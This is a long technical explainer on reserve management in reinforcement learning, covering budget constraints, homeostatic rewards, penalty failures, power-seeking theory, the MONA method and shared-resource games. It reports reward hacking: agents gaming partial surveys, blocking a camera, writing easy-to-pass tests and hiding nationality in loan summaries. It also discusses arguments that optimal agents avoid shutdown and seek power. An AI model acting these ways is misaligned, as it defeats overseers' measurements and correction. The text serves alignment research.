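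The discount factor for the cost, γ_l, matters too. At γ_l = 0.99, a cost of 20 at step 500 counts as only 0.13 against the budget, so an agent can satisfy the constraint while causing large losses late in the task. Setting γ_l to 1 in tasks of fixed length removes this problem.

Another weakness is that the limit applies to an average. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tested two standard methods on balancing a simulated double pendulum, with a cost that built up near a forbidden angle and a budget of 40 per episode. One method combined a learned multiplier with TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policy changes in each update. The other, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), builds the cost limit into the update itself. Both met the budget on average by incurring high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. In the worst cases, the pendulum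 behaved much as it did with no constraint. Similarly, a fleet of delivery robots could have an acceptable average battery level while some robots were stranded.

Sootla and colleagues also tried adjusting the multiplier, λ, with a PID controller, a standard control method that reacts to the size, history and rate of change of an error. Training became steadier, but the final policies performed about as well as with the ordinary multiplier. Even with better control of λ, the constraint still applies to an average.

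### Putting the remaining budget in the state

Like any reserve, a budget has to be part of the state if the agent is to manage it well. Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes at each step according to

z′ = (z − l) / γ_l

The agent receives its usual reward while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty of n per step once z is negative. Sootla and colleagues prove that an infinite penalty would make any optimal policy with a finite total cost stay within budget with probability one, not just on average. In practice they use a large finite n. Because the new problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, standard algorithms can solve it without a multiplier.

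All the Sauté experiments used γ_l = 1, so the agent could use up its budget but never refill it. At γ_l = 0.99 an unused budget would grow by about 1% per step, from 10 to 27 in 100 steps, because later costs are discounted and the agent can therefore incur more of them.

Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each policy on 100 trajectories. In a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright with a budget of 30, they added the budget to three standard algorithms. All three stayed within the budget on every test trajectory, while CPO and the methods with learned multipliers sometimes exceeded it.

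Their tests on the double pendulum separate the contributions of the penalty and the extra state variable:

| Version | Result with a budget of 40 |
|---|---|
| Budget in the state and penalty for overspending | Best overall combination of performance and safety |
| Budget in the state, no penalty | Similar to an agent with no constraint |
| Penalty for overspending, no budget in the state | Low cost, but much worse at the task |

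Without the penalty, the agent has no reason to take its budget into account. When it had the penalty but could not observe its remaining budget, it held back and left part of the budget unspent. Observing the budget mattered much less in the swing-up task, where every trajectory started from nearly the same position, so the pendulum's state already indicated roughly how much the agent had spent. A designer who tested only such a task could wrongly conclude that the agent does not need to observe its budget.

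The size of the penalty, n, mattered less, and the differences between settings were small. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories with excessive costs, but more appeared at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems, because the ordinary costs lie between 0 and 1.

One trained policy can also work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, except that some trajectories overspent. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 reduced the overspending. The same approach could prepare a robot for days when it starts with a partly charged battery.

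Enforcing a strict limit can reduce task performance. In a harder navigation task with a budget of 20, the Sauté agent exceeded the limit on only a few trajectories, but it performed worse on average than the multiplier method and CPO, which regularly exceeded it. Sauté RL also does not prevent agents from exceeding the budget during training, and the version that Sootla and colleagues tested handles only one constraint. Since costs are never negative, the method suits fuel or a spending allowance better than a battery that recharges. It limits only the total cost, so a short-sighted agent can stay within budget by using it all early and then avoiding any action that incurs a cost.

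### Rewarding movement towards a set point

Animals have to manage several reserves at once, such as energy, water and body heat. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that their brains treat an outcome as rewarding to the extent that it brings these reserves closer to their ideal levels, or *set points*. If hᵢ is the level of reserve i and hᵢ* its set point, the *drive* is

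D = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

and the reward for a step is the reduction in drive, D(now) − D(next). Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, which makes a meal more rewarding for a hungrier animal. With one reserve and a drive equal to the square of the deficit, reducing the deficit from 10 to 9 is worth 19, while reducing it from 2 to 1 is worth 3.

They prove that an agent maximising these rewards also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point, provided that γ is below 1. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The return is

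(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears with a weight of −1 in the first bracket and +γ in the second, D₂ with −γ and +γ², and so on. Collecting these terms gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) · (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed, so the highest return comes from the path with the smallest discounted sum of deviations.

At γ = 1, the second term disappears and the proof fails. Suppose an agent starts with a drive of 10. One path reduces the drive straight to 0, and another raises it to 20 before reducing it to 0. At γ = 0.9, the direct path returns 10 and the detour returns −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Without discounting, both return 10, even if a drive of 20 would endanger the animal. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount to stay stable.

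Elsewhere, discounting makes agents neglect their reserves, so this conclusion may seem surprising. It depends on rewarding changes in the reserve. The reward is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential but with γ left out of the formula, and it can be split into two parts:

D(x) − D(x′) = [ D(x) − γD(x′) ] − (1 − γ) · D(x′)

The bracketed term doesn't change the optimal policy. The other term is a penalty at every step of 1−γ times the remaining deviation, so it disappears without discounting (γ = 1). A penalty with a fixed weight on the deviation would still give the agent a reason to stay near the set point.

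The split also shows that when a robot has a job to do as well as a reserve to maintain, raising γ weakens the reserve penalty relative to the reward for work. At γ = 0.99, a deviation of 10 in effect carries a penalty of 0.1 per step. At γ = 0.999, the penalty falls to 0.01 per step, while the reward for each step of work is unchanged. A designer who raises γ to make the robot more far-sighted may therefore have to increase the drive term to compensate.

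A penalty on the reserve level avoids this dependence on γ. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) uses one for a battery that smooths sudden changes in solar power. At each step, the reward penalizes power used and any deviation of the battery's charge from a reference level. Staying near that level leaves the battery able to absorb a surge or cover a drop. The reward also penalizes each new record for battery power, because the record determines how large a battery the owner must buy. This last penalty is linear because new records are rare and a quadratic penalty would give almost no learning signal for a moderate one.

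In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learns to prepare for a loss. In earlier experiments, rats received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days, and when the researchers gave the signal without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent could respond to the signal by warming itself or do nothing, and the alcohol followed an hour later. Averaged over 500 simulated agents, warming became the usual response. It reduced the total discounted deviation from normal temperature over the next 24 hours, even though the agent's temperature was normal when it had to act.

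In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin gave agents a bonus T for eating especially tasty food, regardless of need. Agents that started 50 units below their set point and ate ordinary food settled at the set point, while agents given tasty food of the same nutritional content settled above it. If the drive is the square of the deviation and each meal adds K units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), so a bonus of 100 on a 10-unit meal raises it by 5 units. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses neural networks to extend this kind of model to eating over longer periods. A bonus for each visit to its charger would likewise make a robot keep its charge above its set point.

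## How reserve penalties and long horizons go wrong

A reserve penalty affects an agent only by lowering its return. If draining the reserve adds more to the return than the penalty subtracts, the agent drains the reserve.

### Penalties that become fees

Suppose the agent in the fishery example has γ = 0.95, and the designer wants it to leave 0.40 of the stock in the water, which regrows to 0.412. The designer sets a fixed penalty for every step on which the next stock is below that level. Holding the stock at 0.40 loses the agent 0.0086 per step, because it gives up 0.40 now for 0.412 one step later, which is worth 0.3914 after discounting. If the penalty is 0.008, less than this loss, the agent takes every fish at once and incurs the penalty on every step. From a full stock this returns 0.84, compared with 0.828 for keeping 0.40 in the water.

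A fine of 0.009 is enough to protect the stock, but only at the current price of fish. If the price doubles, holding the stock costs 0.0172 per step and the same fine becomes worth paying again. A flat fine is also the same whether the stock is slightly below the limit or completely gone, so an agent that is going to pay it anyway has no reason to stop partway and takes everything.

### Penalties that cause hoarding

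A penalty that is too high makes the agent protect the reserve instead of using it. Suppose a delivery robot uses one unit of battery per step and regains one unit per step at its charger. At each step, the designer subtracts c from the reward for every unit missing from a full battery. On a trip of n steps, the shortfall rises from 1 to n and then falls back to 0 during recharging. The shortfalls add up to n², so the total penalty for the trip is c·n², ignoring discounting.

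If a 10-step trip earns a reward of 5 and a 20-step trip earns 10, the robot makes both at c = 0.02. At c = 0.03, the short trip still gains 2, but the long one loses 2, so the robot stops serving distant customers. Above c = 0.05, it never leaves the charger. A penalty that starts only below the charge needed to get home would avoid this.

Hoarding can also come from the training environment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an experiment with an agent that had learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them as fast as possible and caused deforestation in new environments. Neither case involved a penalty for low reserves, but the second suggests how one could fail. If reserves never run low during training, the penalty never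 applies and the agent learns nothing from it.

### Agents that stay at the threshold

With a penalty for each unit below a threshold, an agent has no reason to keep more than the threshold requires. Random variation then regularly takes the reserve below it. In the fishery example, suppose regrowth varies slightly from step to step, and the agent with γ = 0.95 loses c for each unit by which the next stock falls short of 0.412. Leaving one more unit in the water costs the agent about 0.04 in discounted reward and saves it c whenever the stock would otherwise fall short. It therefore leaves the amount at which

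probability of falling short ≈ 0.04 / c

With randomness, a penalty of c = 0.08 leaves the stock below the threshold half the time, even though it is twice the minimum that works without randomness. Reducing this to 10% of the time requires a penalty of 0.4.

An agent's safety margin fits only the variation it met in training. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a margin of 1.28 standard deviations leaves a 10% chance of falling short. If the standard deviation doubles after training and the agent does not adapt, the stock falls short 26% of the time. A designer who knows where real damage begins should put the threshold well above that point.

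### Readings that stay high while the reserve falls

A penalty depends on a measurement, which the agent may be able to keep high without keeping the reserve high. Suppose the fishery has ten equal, separate zones. The designer surveys one, multiplies the result by ten to estimate the whole stock, and applies a penalty of 0.04 for each missing unit. If the designer surveyed every zone, this penalty would make an agent with γ = 0.95 leave 0.40 of the stock.

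In the nine zones outside the survey, fishing does not affect the reading, so the agent takes every fish however high the penalty is. In the surveyed zone, each fish counts ten times, which makes the effective penalty 0.4 per unit. A penalty of about 0.103 is enough to stop fishing altogether, and 0.4 is far above that, so the agent takes nothing there. The survey therefore shows a full stock when 90% of the fish are gone.

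Some agents have learned to interfere with their own measurements, though the one in this example does not interfere with the survey. Thorstad describes an agent that earned more reward when fewer unwatered tomatoes were visible, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

### Penalties that make stopping attractive

If an episode can end early, a penalty at every step can make ending it the agent's best option. Suppose a rover with a drained battery needs 100 steps to recharge and then receives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, those later rewards have a discounted value of 36.6 at the start of recharging. A penalty of 0.6 per step while the battery is low has a discounted total of 38.0 over the 100 steps, so recharging returns −1.4. If tipping over ends the episode with a reward of 0, the optimal policy is to tip over instead of recharging.

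The bearings that incurred no further costs after failing had the same problem. One remedy is to penalize the rover for tipping over by the discounted sum of the penalties it would have received if its battery had stayed low forever. At γ = 0.99, this is 0.6/0.01 = 60, which is always more than the penalties it could avoid by tipping over.

### An agent that cannot lose more than it has

An agent can also be shielded from part of a loss when its reserve runs out. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose rewards add to or reduce a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It earns nothing more, but it also does not bear any loss beyond its budget. An agent with budget b therefore experiences a reward R as

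max(−b, R)

They call this *limited liability*, after the rule that protects a company's owners from debts larger than their investment.

Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If it falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. A satisfied user adds 10 to the budget and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, very detailed one:

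| Response | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with budget 10, one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant loses only 10 whether the penalty is −20 or −100. The extreme answer then looks best, because it fails half as often and the size of the failure no longer matters. With one round left, the extreme answer looks best at any budget below 50.

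The agent also loses its future rewards if the conversation ends, which pushes it back toward the safer response when many rounds remain. With a budget of 10, the extreme answer has a 5% chance of ending the conversation, and asking for more detail has none. If the remaining rounds are worth V whichever response the agent gives, asking returns 1 + V and the extreme answer returns 9 + 0.95V, so asking is better when V is above 160. This is only a rough guide, because a satisfied user also leaves the agent with a larger budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate that the agent stops choosing the extreme answer somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

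Low budgets can therefore make the same agent reckless near the end of a task and cautious far from it. Neither behavior suits a designer who wants the moderate answer. A cautious assistant that keeps asking for detail earns a reward of 1 per round instead of 7. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove that with a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

### When the agent's risks differ from the designer's

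Jarne Ornia and colleagues identify two conditions under which this behaviour conflicts with the interests of the *principal*, the person the agent acts for. The first is that the principal bears losses that the agent does not, such as a company's debts after a trading agent has emptied its account. The agent then takes risks near the end that the principal would refuse. The second is that the principal cares about a longer period than the agent plans for, so the agent becomes reckless near the end of its own planning period, while the principal still has much to lose.

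A larger penalty on the bad outcome does not solve the first problem. An assistant with a budget of 10 receives −10 whether the penalty is −100 or −1,000,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding an alternative instead. They prove that this can always rule out an unwanted outcome if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the action that risks it. In the example, asking for detail meets this condition. A bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes asking better than the extreme answer, but the principal then gets a response worth 1, although the moderate answer was worth 7.

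Their result assumes that the designer can reward outcomes but not actions. A designer who can observe the action could penalize an extreme answer by slightly more than 1, which would make the moderate answer best. A designer who controls the training reward could instead record the full loss on the final step, even if the agent's account cannot cover it. This would return the expected rewards to 7 and 4.5.

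For the second problem, Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest a longer planning horizon. They estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe and risky actions. The horizon may therefore have to be much longer if the safe action is only slightly safer, but a longer horizon can make the agent too cautious. Their model has a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly, so it does not show how quickly a learning agent would find either behaviour.

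They also tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on a small version of the game. Each model started with $1 and in each round could either take a certain $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10. The game ended if it ran out of money. With three rounds, flipping first gives an expected final budget of $6.88, and taking the certain dollar first gives $6.50. The three reasoning models chose the flip when told to compute as much as they needed, and the certain dollar when told to limit their reasoning. The other two models took the certain dollar under both instructions. With ten rounds, all five models always took the certain dollar.

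Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The prompt instructed the models to maximise expected returns, so the flip was correct if they owed nothing after going bankrupt. The prompt did not specify this, but OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flip even though it expected a loss to leave it at −$9, in which case the certain dollar would be the better choice.

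### Patience and the value of keeping options

A long horizon makes an agent protect the things it needs later, including its own continued operation. Some AI safety researchers consider this dangerous. According to the *instrumental convergence* thesis, a few intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue them. A reserve is a resource, so a patient agent might withhold it from people as well as save it for later.

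Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make part of this argument precise. They define the *power* of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

power(s) = (1−γ)/γ · E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

V is the optimal value function for a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

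For example, suppose a vehicle uses one unit of fuel to reach each new place along a one-way road and can park forever at any place it reaches. Each place has a random reward between 0 and 1. With k units of fuel, the vehicle can choose among k + 1 places, and for γ close to 1 its power is the expected reward of the best one, (k+1)/(k+2). This is 0.5 with an empty tank, 0.67 with one unit and 0.91 with nine. A full tank is useful for most reward functions even if none rewards having fuel.

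The more patient the agent is, the more these options affect its choice. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go to a junction that leads to nine places where it can stay forever, again with random rewards. At γ = 0, it compares only the reward for being shut down with the reward at the junction, so it shuts down half the time. At γ close to 1, it shuts down only if that state has a higher reward than all nine places, which happens one time in ten. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the more general point that greedier policies may tend to gain short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power.

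The theorems of Turner and colleagues differ in how much they assume:

- At any γ, most reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open, provided the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one. Few environments are that symmetrical.
- For an agent that maximises average reward, most reward functions favour larger sets of long-run outcomes. This covers many more environments and usually means avoiding shutdown, because a shut-down agent has only one outcome left.
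- For γ close to 1, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this.

"Most" refers to the possible ways of rearranging the same rewards among the states. For every arrangement that favours the smaller set, swapping some rewards gives one that favours the larger. Turner and colleagues note that designers do not choose rewards at random, but that it may still be hard to specify rewards that don't create a bad incentive to seek power. They also show that gaining more power is not always optimal. In one small environment, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

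The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other decision procedures, as long as changing a procedure's parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another.

### How much do these results predict?

Thorstad argues that the results from Turner and colleagues do not support fears of a catastrophe. Power can help an agent reach its goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it, just as most people could use more money but would not rob a bank. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity and would accept the consequences. In Thorstad's view, Turner and colleagues show at most that an agent would resist shutdown, and say little about how far it would go or what it would want.

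The fuel example supports the point about degree. Going from no fuel to one unit raises the vehicle's power by 0.17, while going from nine units to ten raises it by less than 0.01. If collecting the tenth unit has even a small lasting downside, the vehicle does better without it. This depends on the rewards being bounded and evenly spread. An agent whose reward keeps growing with the resources it uses would have a reason to keep collecting them.

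Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would pursue badly specified goals literally. The evidence includes GPT-4o's refusal when asked whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. A model's answer to a question is weak evidence about how it would behave after long training on a reward that favoured different behaviour.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to earlier work by Thorstad and others with a partial defence of the thesis that they will. Tarsney drops the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards and considers any agent that maximises expected utility in a finite decision tree. Even without information about which outcomes the agent prefers, Tarsney finds that power is useful for most goals. However, the agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. One option might offer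 more money and another more information, and which gives more power can depend on what the agent wants. The thesis predicts behaviour better when an agent could gain almost complete control, because that helps with nearly every goal. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves.

The dispute matters to anyone designing a reserve penalty because a penalty that makes an agent conserve a reserve also gives it a reason to resist anyone who would draw the reserve down. Penalising that resistance may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that negative feedback for visible power-seeking could reward hidden forms of it, much as the partial survey left the agent free to fish outside the surveyed area.

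### Training without patience

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose removing the agent's patience and letting a person supply the foresight. Their method, described in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

This is equivalent to γ = 0. The *approval* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. It has the same role as the exact correction for a short-sighted agent, which at γ = 0 adds γ*·V*(s′) to the reward. Unlike that correction, the approval comes from what the overseer expects and must not depend on what happens after the action.

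MONA is meant to prevent plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to obtain dishonestly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of these.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" tests its method in a grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both in. Ignoring discounting, this earns more reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, so the step penalty does little to discourage it. The agent learned to block the camera when it optimised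 over a long horizon, but not with MONA. The approval in this test came from the value function of a policy that already behaved well, sometimes with added noise. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

Two experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave similar results:

- In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
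- In the other, it rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, but with MONA it did not.

The protection failed when the approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and based the approval on the copy's decision. The model again learned to pass the nationality on. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which also reproduces the original work, describes the range of possible approval signals as an open problem. The more the signal depends on outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

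### What short horizons give up

MONA does not stop an agent from misbehaving in a single step or from influencing the overseer. It removes only the training incentive for long plans, so a model could still carry one out for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues expect agents trained with MONA to perform worse, since an agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour.

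For a reserve, the main drawback is that conservation depends entirely on the overseer. In the fishery example, suppose the overseer gives an agent with γ = 0 approval of a for each unit of fish in the next stock. The agent leaves the amount s at which a·f′(s) = 1. At a = 0.99, it leaves 0.40, as a designer with γ* = 0.99 would want. At a = 0.95, it takes every fish, and at a = 1.05 it leaves 0.98. As with a price on leftover stock, an error of a few percent can empty the fishery or almost close it. If the overseer does not foresee a shortage, the agent cannot learn about it from later losses.

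The case for MONA is therefore strongest where people can judge an action better than they can measure its results. MONA is likely to help less in a warehouse with accurate stock counts and well-understood demand than in a setting where the agent can alter its own records.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an intermediate version, where the agent optimises actual rewards over a fixed number of steps and relies on approval for everything later. A designer could make that period longer than the reserve's lead time, so that the agent experiences the shortages it causes. This is safe only if tampering takes longer to pay off than conserving. A fish stock cut to 0.1 needs about 45 steps to return to half of capacity, but an agent might block a camera and profit from it in far fewer steps.

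## Reserves shared by several learning agents

A patient owner conserves a fishery because the owner later catches the fish that grow from those left in the water. When several agents fish the same water, others can take what one of them leaves. Suppose N agents in the fishery example each take an equal share of the stock above some level s. An extra unit that one agent leaves becomes f′(s) units at the next step, but that agent catches only 1/N of them, so leaving it pays only if

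γ · f′(s) / N > 1

Because f′(s) never exceeds 1.05, two agents fail this test at every discount factor, including γ = 1, while a single owner passes it at any γ above 0.952 if the stock is low enough.

Patience can still help if agents respond to overfishing. Suppose they agree to leave 0.40 of the stock, and all start taking everything if the stock ever falls below that level. At γ = 0.99, the future catch is worth about 1.2 in total, or 0.60 to each of two agents. Breaking the agreement lets an agent take only about 0.40 at once, so two agents keep the agreement. With four agents, each share is worth only 0.30, so an agent gains more by breaking it. At γ = 0.999, the future catch is worth about 12, so the same agreement can hold among up to 29 agents.

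Sharing also raises the penalty that a designer needs. A lone agent with γ = 0.95 leaves 0.40 in the water if it pays 0.04 per unit of missing stock. If there are N agents and each pays for the whole shortfall, the necessary charge is

0.99 − 0.95/N = 0.99 · (1 − 1/N) + 0.04/N

The charge is 0.515 for two agents and 0.895 for ten. The first term on the right makes up for the fish that the others would catch, and the second makes up for discounting. With two agents, competition accounts for 0.495 of the charge and discounting for 0.02, so raising γ to 0.99 would remove almost none of the problem.

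### Agents that learned to empty an orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied how such agents behave when they have to learn by trial and error. Twelve agents collected apples on a grid. At each step, a picked apple had a 10% chance of growing back if at least five apples were nearby, a 1% chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Each agent learned separately, using deep Q-learning with a default γ of 0.99, in episodes of 1,000 steps.

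Their sustainability measure is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

S = average over agents of (average step at which that agent earned a reward)

A group that picks apples evenly throughout an episode scores about 500, and one that strips the orchard evenly over the first 200 steps scores about 100. The score does not depend on how many apples the agents collect, so a group that picked only a handful late in the episode would also score well. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked the total harvest too.

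For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were poor at harvesting and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good enough to strip the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as when the agents had moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered because the agents learned to shoot each other with a beam. This left fewer of them picking apples at any moment, so the orchard had time to regrow, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended.

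A lone agent learned a nearly optimal, sustainable policy, which suggests that competition caused the depletion. The comparison is inexact, however, because the lone agent had a smaller map. Perolat and colleagues designed the larger map so that a single agent could not deplete it.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of part of the map and harvested sustainably there, while they depleted the rest. It also collected more apples than they did. Controlling a territory gave the agent a reason to conserve again, but a designer may not want an agent that protects a reserve by keeping everyone else out. Rewards became more unequal on maps with walled areas that were easy to defend.

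### Charging agents while they take too much

Hughes and colleagues looked for a reward that would make agents restrain themselves or each other. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define an *intertemporal social dilemma* as a game in which a group does better if everyone cooperates, but each agent does best over a short enough period by not cooperating. They used two such games with five agents each:

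- Harvest resembles the orchard of Perolat and colleagues. Agents have to refrain from picking the last apples in an area.
- In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples elsewhere. Someone has to leave the apples to clean it, and at the start there is too much waste for any apple to grow.

In both games, an agent could pay 1 to fine another agent 50. Agents trained on their own rewards with a standard algorithm failed to cooperate in either game. Hughes and colleagues then reduced each agent's reward when its recent earnings differed from the others':

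reward for agent i = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's ordinary reward, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually count for less. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, loosely like envy, and the β term for earning more, loosely like guilt. The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. With five agents, being 1 behind another agent lowers an agent's reward by 1.25, and being 1 ahead lowers it by 0.0125.

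In Cleanup, groups cooperated when all five agents had the guilt term, with two agents regularly cleaning the river. The envy term did not help. In Harvest, one agent with the envy term was enough to keep the orchard alive, because it fined agents that took too much, but the group lost a large part of its reward to fines. The guilt term helped only a little.

The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed these extra terms. Molinghen and Lenaerts found similar damage from delaying a shaping reward by a few steps. An agent that takes too much immediately earns more reward than the others, long before the apples run out, so the extra terms can act as an early warning. This suggests that the ordinary agents failed partly because they could not connect their harvest with the later shortage. But the terms also change what each agent gains from cooperating, so the experiment does not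 show how much of the failure came from credit assignment alone.

Neither term measures the reserve, so if all five agents overharvest equally, they earn the same amount and receive no penalty. Hughes and colleagues also note that agents with the guilt term are easy to exploit, so every agent in the group needs it.

### When patience makes cooperation an equilibrium

An *equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) calculated when cooperation is an equilibrium under a risk of collapse. They found that this depends on the discount factor, the severity of the collapse and the number of agents.

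*Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024) analyzes the two-agent version. While the environment is prosperous, each agent can contribute 5 per year to a shared project, which multiplies contributions by 1.2 and divides the result equally. If both contribute, each gains 1. If only one does, that agent loses 2 and the other gains 3. If neither does, both get 0. Each agent that does not contribute adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of collapse. After a collapse, both agents suffer a fixed yearly loss, and the yearly chance of recovery is 0.01%.

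Barfuss's formulas give the yearly loss that makes contributing worthwhile:

| γ | Contributing pays if the other agent contributes, for losses above | Contributing pays whatever the other does, for losses above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| 0.98 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 4.2 |

At γ = 0.98, a loss of 2 produces a tragedy, in which neither agent contributes. With a loss of 5, each contributes only if it expects the other to, so both contributing and neither contributing are equilibria. With a loss of 10, each contributes whatever the other does, which the 2020 paper calls a comedy of the commons. If the loss is below about 4, no discount factor makes it worthwhile for an agent to contribute if the other never does.

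A planner controlling both agents would have them both contribute in every case in the table, however small the loss, so discounting matters only because the agents decide separately. A low γ makes each agent ignore the collapse, which would otherwise outweigh the advantage of leaving the other to contribute.

Larger groups need the threat of a more severe collapse before their members will contribute, as Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* explains. In an extension of the two-agent calculation at γ = 0.99, the loss needed to make an agent contribute when all the others do rises from 1 with two agents to 21 with ten and about 250 with a hundred. An agent in a large group that withholds its contribution adds only a small part of the risk but still saves nearly the whole contribution. In the 2020 paper, the critical loss per agent approaches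 a constant for large groups, and this constant does not depend on how much the project multiplies contributions.

These agents respond only to the current state of the environment. They cannot punish each other, build a reputation or make agreements, so the results show the effect of patience without these mechanisms.

### Telling discounting from competition

Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024), in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, study agents that affect each other through the environment. In a simple version from an exercise accompanying Barfuss's notes, each agent's immediate reward depends only on its own action and the state of the environment. This is the collapse example with several users, who share responsibility for the risk.

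Take the earlier numbers, with a 5% chance of collapse per step if everyone applies high pressure, a 1% chance of recovery, and half the reward for caution. The discount factor above which caution is optimal depends on who else uses the environment:

| Who decides | Caution is optimal above γ = |
|---|---|
| One owner | 0.956 |
| One of two users, if the other is cautious | 0.984 |
| One of five users, if the others are cautious | 0.9998 |
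| One of six or more users, if the others are cautious | never |
| One of two users, if the other applies high pressure | never |

If two agents with γ = 0.95 degrade the environment, discounting is enough to explain it, because a single owner with the same γ would too. If they degrade it at γ = 0.97, the cause is competition, because a single owner would be cautious. A designer can apply the same test to other shared reserves by finding the best joint policy for all the agents at their own discount factor. If that policy drains the reserve, the problem is the objective, as it would be with a single agent. If the policy conserves the reserve but the agents drain it, either they need a reason to trust or restrain each other, or they have failed to learn.

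With six or more users, raising γ cannot make caution an equilibrium in this example. One user's high pressure adds less than one percentage point to the chance of collapse, and the environment recovers after about 100 steps on average. Even without discounting, the user's doubled reward while the environment is prosperous makes up for the time the environment spends degraded. The other users lose reward, but their losses are not part of that user's return.

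### Training the allocator instead of the users

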